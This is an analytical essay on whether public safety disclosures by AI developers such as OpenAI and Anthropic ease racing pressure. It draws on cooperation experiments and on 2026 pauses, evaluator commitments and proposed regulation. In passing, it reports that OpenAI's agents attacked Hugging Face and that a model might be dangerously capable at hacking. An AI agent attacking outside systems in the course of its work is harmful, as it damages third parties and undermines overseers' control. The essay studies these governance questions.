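Comparing two industries cannot show which of the four causes mattered most, because INPO had all four and early Responsible Care had only one. But the comparison suggests that a shared reputation and a common code are not enough.

Airlines compete hard and have a good safety record, which suggests that competition for customers need not prevent safety. According to the BP commission, there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s but only four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. Airlines and regulators now pool safety data and incident reports, but the accident figures cannot show how much sharing helped, because aircraft, navigation and regulation all improved over the same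 decades. Airlines also had a strong commercial reason to improve safety, because in the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly.

### Experiments on talking and observing

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible when studying the history of an industry. In a typical social dilemma experiment, each player receives some money and chooses whether to keep it or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. Researchers let some groups talk before they choose.

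People cooperate much more when they can talk to each other. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992. Face-to-face discussion raised the rate of cooperation by about 45 percentage points in games played once, and discussion before each round raised it by about 40 points in repeated games.

Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found that communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, so the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. A published safety framework is more like a written message than a conversation, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much such documents could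 increase cooperation.

These results count against the strictest version of the cheap-talk argument, because real players often keep promises they could break without penalty, and believe such promises from others. Some probably feel bound by their word, and talking can also help a group agree on what everyone should do.

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2002), John Duffy and Nick Feltovich let some players send a message about their next move and let others see what their opponent had done in the previous round. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken, an anti-coordination game like the one with the two drivers. Either kind of information led to better results than none, and which kind worked better depended on the game. This supports having AI developers disclose a record of their past release decisions as well as make promises about future ones.

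The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that visible conduct can also spread carelessness, since players copied unsafe moves. But the researchers did not vary whether players could talk or have their conduct verified, so the experiment cannot show whether talking or verification would have slowed the race.

### From students to companies

Most players in these experiments are students who can win or lose a few dollars in about an hour, and keeping a promise may earn them the approval of the people in the room. A developer that keeps a promise to delay a model could lose billions of dollars in sales, and its executives have duties to shareholders who have never met the rival or promised it anything.

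A student also makes and carries out a promise alone, whereas in a company one executive may make the promise, another may control the budget, and both may have left by the time it comes due. Experimenters have repeatedly found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against other groups cooperate less than individuals do. The large effect of face-to-face talk may therefore shrink when the players are organizations.

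The experiments also leave out much of what makes disclosure difficult. Players know the payoffs, the choices are simple, and the experimenter reports results truthfully. AI developers do not know how much a delay will hurt them or how dangerous the next model will be, and they may disagree about what counts as being careful.

Some differences make cooperation easier for companies than for students in a single anonymous game. Companies deal with one another for years, have reputations to protect, and can sign contracts, hire inspectors and ask governments to enforce rules. The experiments are good evidence that communication can change what people do in a collective action problem, but we can't use a 45-point rise among students to predict how much two AI companies would change.

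## Whether disclosure has eased competitive pressure in AI

Students in laboratory experiments cooperate more when they can talk to each other. Testing whether disclosure has helped AI developers requires looking at what they did after hearing about a rival's practices, and 2026 offers several cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, held back models and called for a slower pace, sometimes within hours of each other. OpenAI clearly copied Anthropic in one case, but in most of the others the company that acted second had a good reason of its own.

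### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that disclosure has eased competitive pressure would be a developer that learned of a rival's safety practice and then kept or increased its own safety effort, making a sacrifice it would otherwise have avoided. The developer must have learned of the practice first, or the disclosure couldn't have influenced it. The sacrifice matters because a developer under intense competitive pressure can still issue a statement, so a statement alone wouldn't show that the pressure had eased.

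It is harder to know what the developer would have done otherwise. If Birch delays a model on Monday and Alder delays one on Friday, Birch's delay may have reassured Alder, but an accident the week before may instead have frightened both into delaying.

AI developers had at least four shared reasons of this kind in 2026. Incidents were the most obvious. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the main turning point in OpenAI's internal governance, according to ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026). The threat of regulation was another. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. Investors were watching both OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees were also alarmed. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies,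 resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Disclosure may also work without outsiders noticing. If Alder planned to cut its tests from ten weeks to six, but kept them at ten after reading about Birch's safety team, outsiders would see no change. They would be equally unlikely to notice if bad news about Birch led Alder to cut its tests.

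### Signs that the pressure remains

In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Better testing tools might explain part of the change.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant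 lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's condition depends on how careful a rival is, which governance disclosure could show. Disclosure does not change how close a rival is, which is what Anthropic's condition depends on. If Google gave its head of safety a veto over releases, the news might help keep OpenAI's safeguards in place, but it would not lengthen Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's condition resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

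Such conditions do not prove that the companies are racing to the bottom, because matching a rival's conduct can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game. A rival that expects its own carelessness to weaken OpenAI's safeguards has another reason to be careful. But OpenAI can apply its condition sensibly only if it knows what its rivals do, and Altman and Brockman conceded in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that it often does not. The condition may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework.

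A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

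OpenAI could reason in the same way if it thought itself the safer company, and then neither would stop. Honest disclosure could remove this reason for staying ahead if Anthropic learned that OpenAI's practices were as good as its own, because the 20-point gap would disappear. But it could also confirm the gap, or show that it was larger than Anthropic had thought.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing it.

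The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Chen, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Some of them help decide how fast their companies move, so their testimony is stronger evidence than an outsider's. If earlier disclosures had already made restraint safe for their companies, they would have had less reason to ask a government for help. But the letter does not show how much safety work anyone dropped, and people who work on AI have an interest in blaming competition for their employers' choices.

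The letter was also a modest form of disclosure. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. After July, Amodei knew that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted a way to slow down, and Pachocki knew that Amodei knew. But neither had learned anything about who could stop a training run at the other's company.

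### Releases after the September declarations

Frontier developers kept releasing models after Amodei and Altman called on September 12 for a slower pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

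A release is weak evidence of carelessness, because the company may have finished its tests. Some of these models were also probably in training before September. The overall speed of development is more informative. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress in a year. Anthropic's six-week delay stopped much less work, since it applied only to the pretraining of one model.

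### Apparent responses between OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the apparent reciprocity in 2026 was between these two companies. The dates of their actions and their stated reasons give some idea of whether one company's disclosure led the other to act.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What its rival had disclosed first | Reason the company gave | Did the disclosure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
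| June | OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development | Anthropic had called for the option to pause a few days earlier | AI that does AI research would soon set the pace of progress | Possibly |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Nothing that OpenAI cited | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Probably not |
| September 12 | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic had made the same promise that day | Altman called it a "great idea" | Almost certainly |
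| Late September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Amodei had called for a slower pace | Safety and security work | Unclear |
| By October 26 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | OpenAI had announced pauses | Better security and alignment | Possibly |
| November 30 | OpenAI called for shared limits and standards | Anthropic had announced its delay about five hours earlier | People must stay in control of AI | Probably not |

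OpenAI gave up nothing in the June exchange. The company listed building an automated AI researcher among its goals in the same post in which it floated slowing down, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. It had also been interested in coordination before Anthropic's call. The previous November, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it had asked frontier developers to agree on safety principles and share what they learned.

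OpenAI gave up more when it paused in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons, both about its own systems: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

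Anthropic could have responded to this pause with its own, but Axios reported that it first said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might make such a pause necessary. That may have been true, but the exchange shows that a pause is an ambiguous signal. A rival can take it as proof that a company is careful or that its models are out of control.

#### The promise to admit evaluators

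The best example of one developer following another is from September 12. Altman matched Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators shortly after Amodei published it, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the same unusual practice on the same day without Amodei's essay. It admitted evaluators nine weeks later, on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

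On September 11, the day before the essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees that week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, though he thought some would refuse. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) links to the report. Pachocki had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

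Altman's promise is also weak evidence that he trusted Anthropic more. He may have felt safer being open because Anthropic had gone first, or he may not have wanted OpenAI to look worse than its rival four days after Coxon's resignation. The second explanation is Amodei's race to the top, which doesn't require trust. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought focusing on safety was worthwhile, despite the drawbacks, to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. He seems to have been more concerned about the public's confidence than Anthropic's.

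OpenAI also announced that day that it would not sell shares to the public until 2027. Altman said that doing so then would have been unwise, given everything the company had to do on safety. The postponement spared OpenAI some pressure from new shareholders, which could have made later pauses easier regardless of what Anthropic did.

#### OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused in September at what it called a "real competitive cost" and without knowing its rivals' standards, so it seems to have slowed down without much trust in those rivals. The Alder and Birch example shows how this can happen. After a bad accident, Alder may expect to gain less from cutting corners, so it needs less trust in Birch before it will be careful itself.

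Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an accident. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He wrote that no safety or security incident at Anthropic had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January.

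Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. OpenAI's pauses may therefore have influenced the decision. If Anthropic's closest rival had already lost several weeks, Anthropic could lose a similar amount of time without falling behind. But Amodei did not give this as a reason, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have decided differently without those pauses.

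Amodei wrote that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the six-week delay happened as described, it would equal almost half of a three-month lead. According to Tech Trenches, he had also written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic may have been able to accept these delays because it was ahead, whatever it thought of its rivals' safety practices.

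Outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic will decide for itself when its security is good enough. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage of training. Another thought an employee would expose such a deception. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

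The delay may have been less costly than it looked, because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30. If investors were rewarding restraint, a company would lose less by being careful alone and would need to trust its rivals less. But the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Amodei's essay also contained the good commercial news that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

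Anthropic's other new commitment was smaller. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The wait should give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successors. A rival could easily copy this rule, and if one did and cited Anthropic, the connection between the two companies' decisions would be clearer than for most events of 2026.

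#### OpenAI's statement on November 30

*ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes both companies as hitting the brakes within five hours of each other, but OpenAI announced no new pause that day. Altman and Brockman proposed the shared safety standards described earlier and limits on how far AI should surpass people.

Five hours is probably too little time to write such a proposal, though OpenAI could have published an existing draft earlier than planned. The statement built on an essay Pachocki published on November 22, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI also had its own reason to choose November 30, because it was ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, which Altman marked by reposting his original announcement. Grande (2026), in the legal news service Law360, writes that the two companies'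 leaders spoke "separately".

### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

OpenAI and Anthropic had already said publicly that they were worried about the pace of AI, so agreement between them is fairly weak evidence that disclosure eases competitive pressure. The evidence would be stronger if disclosure changed the conduct of a developer less inclined to slow down.

The evidence on the other developers is mixed. Senior employees of Google and Meta signed the July letter, and ABC News listed Elon Musk among the industry leaders who had said in September that AI development needed to slow down. But such statements do not commit a company to anything. That same month, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Disclosures about capability, like this one, can make rivals hurry.

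Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay equals roughly a quarter of a 6-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month lead. The lead would stay the same if Chinese developers slowed down as well, but if they used the time to catch up, American companies would find the next delay harder to justify.

It is too early to know how any of these companies will respond to the events of November 30. A chief executive can praise or criticize a delay within hours, but longer testing or a postponed training run takes weeks to become visible. The first evidence will probably come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start pretraining. By then its rivals will have had time to adopt a waiting period, postpone a training run of their own, or use the delay to overtake it.

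### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei believes in the race to the top, but in his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

A voluntary arrangement can fail because some developers stay out of it. In the earlier example with four rivals, suppose Alder trusts three completely and gives the fourth an even chance of being careful. The chance that all four will be careful is 0.5, still below Alder's threshold of 0.57. The first three could publish every document they own without changing Alder's decision. Only the fourth could change that decision, and it may have no interest in doing so.

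A law could change the fourth company's payoffs without its consent. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cutting corners is worth 12 to a company if its rival is careful and 4 if its rival is not, while being careful is worth 10 and 0 in the same two cases. If a law imposed an expected penalty of 5 on careless companies, after allowing for the chance that they aren't caught, cutting corners would be worth 7 or −1. Being careful would then be better in both cases, and the company would need no trust. If the expected penalty were only 3, the company would still need trust of at least 0.5, which disclosure could help provide.

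Amodei's proposed law would cover more of what happens inside AI companies than most of their voluntary disclosures do. According to Mynavi News, developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

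The law would also require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than 15 days. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the rules.

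These requirements would give rivals more information. They would also be harder for a company to abandon, because they would be law. Anthropic could drop its unconditional pledge to pause because the pledge was its own policy.

A law's effect also depends on its enforcement. Mowshowitz thinks Meta or SpaceXAI could game risk reports if they chose to. His doubts extend to tests and audits that give nobody the power to act on the results. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks the rules would protect large companies from newcomers.

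An American law would not bind a Chinese developer working in China. Amodei wants to combine controls on chip exports with international negotiation. ABC News reports that in his September essay he thought the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Competing governments are therefore least likely to accept the speed limit, which would do the most to ease competitive pressure.

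### What disclosure could do before a law exists

Developers can inform one another without waiting for Congress. Altman said in September that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin addressing safety. OpenAI let in its first embedded evaluators nine weeks later, while the federal law Amodei described in late November was still an outline. In his comment on the July letter, Schulman wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

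Developers in different countries can also share their practices without a treaty. A developer in Beijing can read Anthropic's release procedure and publish its own in reply. Each would then know a little more about who could stop the release of the other's next model, without learning how capable that model was. An American law could not require the Chinese company to take part, but the company might do so if it also feared an accident and wanted its rivals to slow down.

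Neither company could easily check the other's account. The American developer might be unable to interview Chinese employees, and both governments would probably hesitate to let foreign evaluators into laboratories they consider important to national security. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it would not show either side how the other's companies make decisions. Cross-border disclosures about governance would therefore begin mostly as claims that rivals could not verify and would have to compare with each company's conduct over time.

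Voluntary practices can also help lawmakers write better rules. Lawmakers could learn from Anthropic's 14-day wait how much research a waiting period delays and how often staff disagree about whether a project counts as safety work. That could help Congress decide whether 60 days is too long or too short. But a developer could also cite its voluntary practices as a reason not to pass a law. Amodei has asked for binding rules while adopting weaker versions of some of them. Altman welcomed a federal framework in September, but OpenAI's November statement relied on coordination between developers and proposed no new law, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*.
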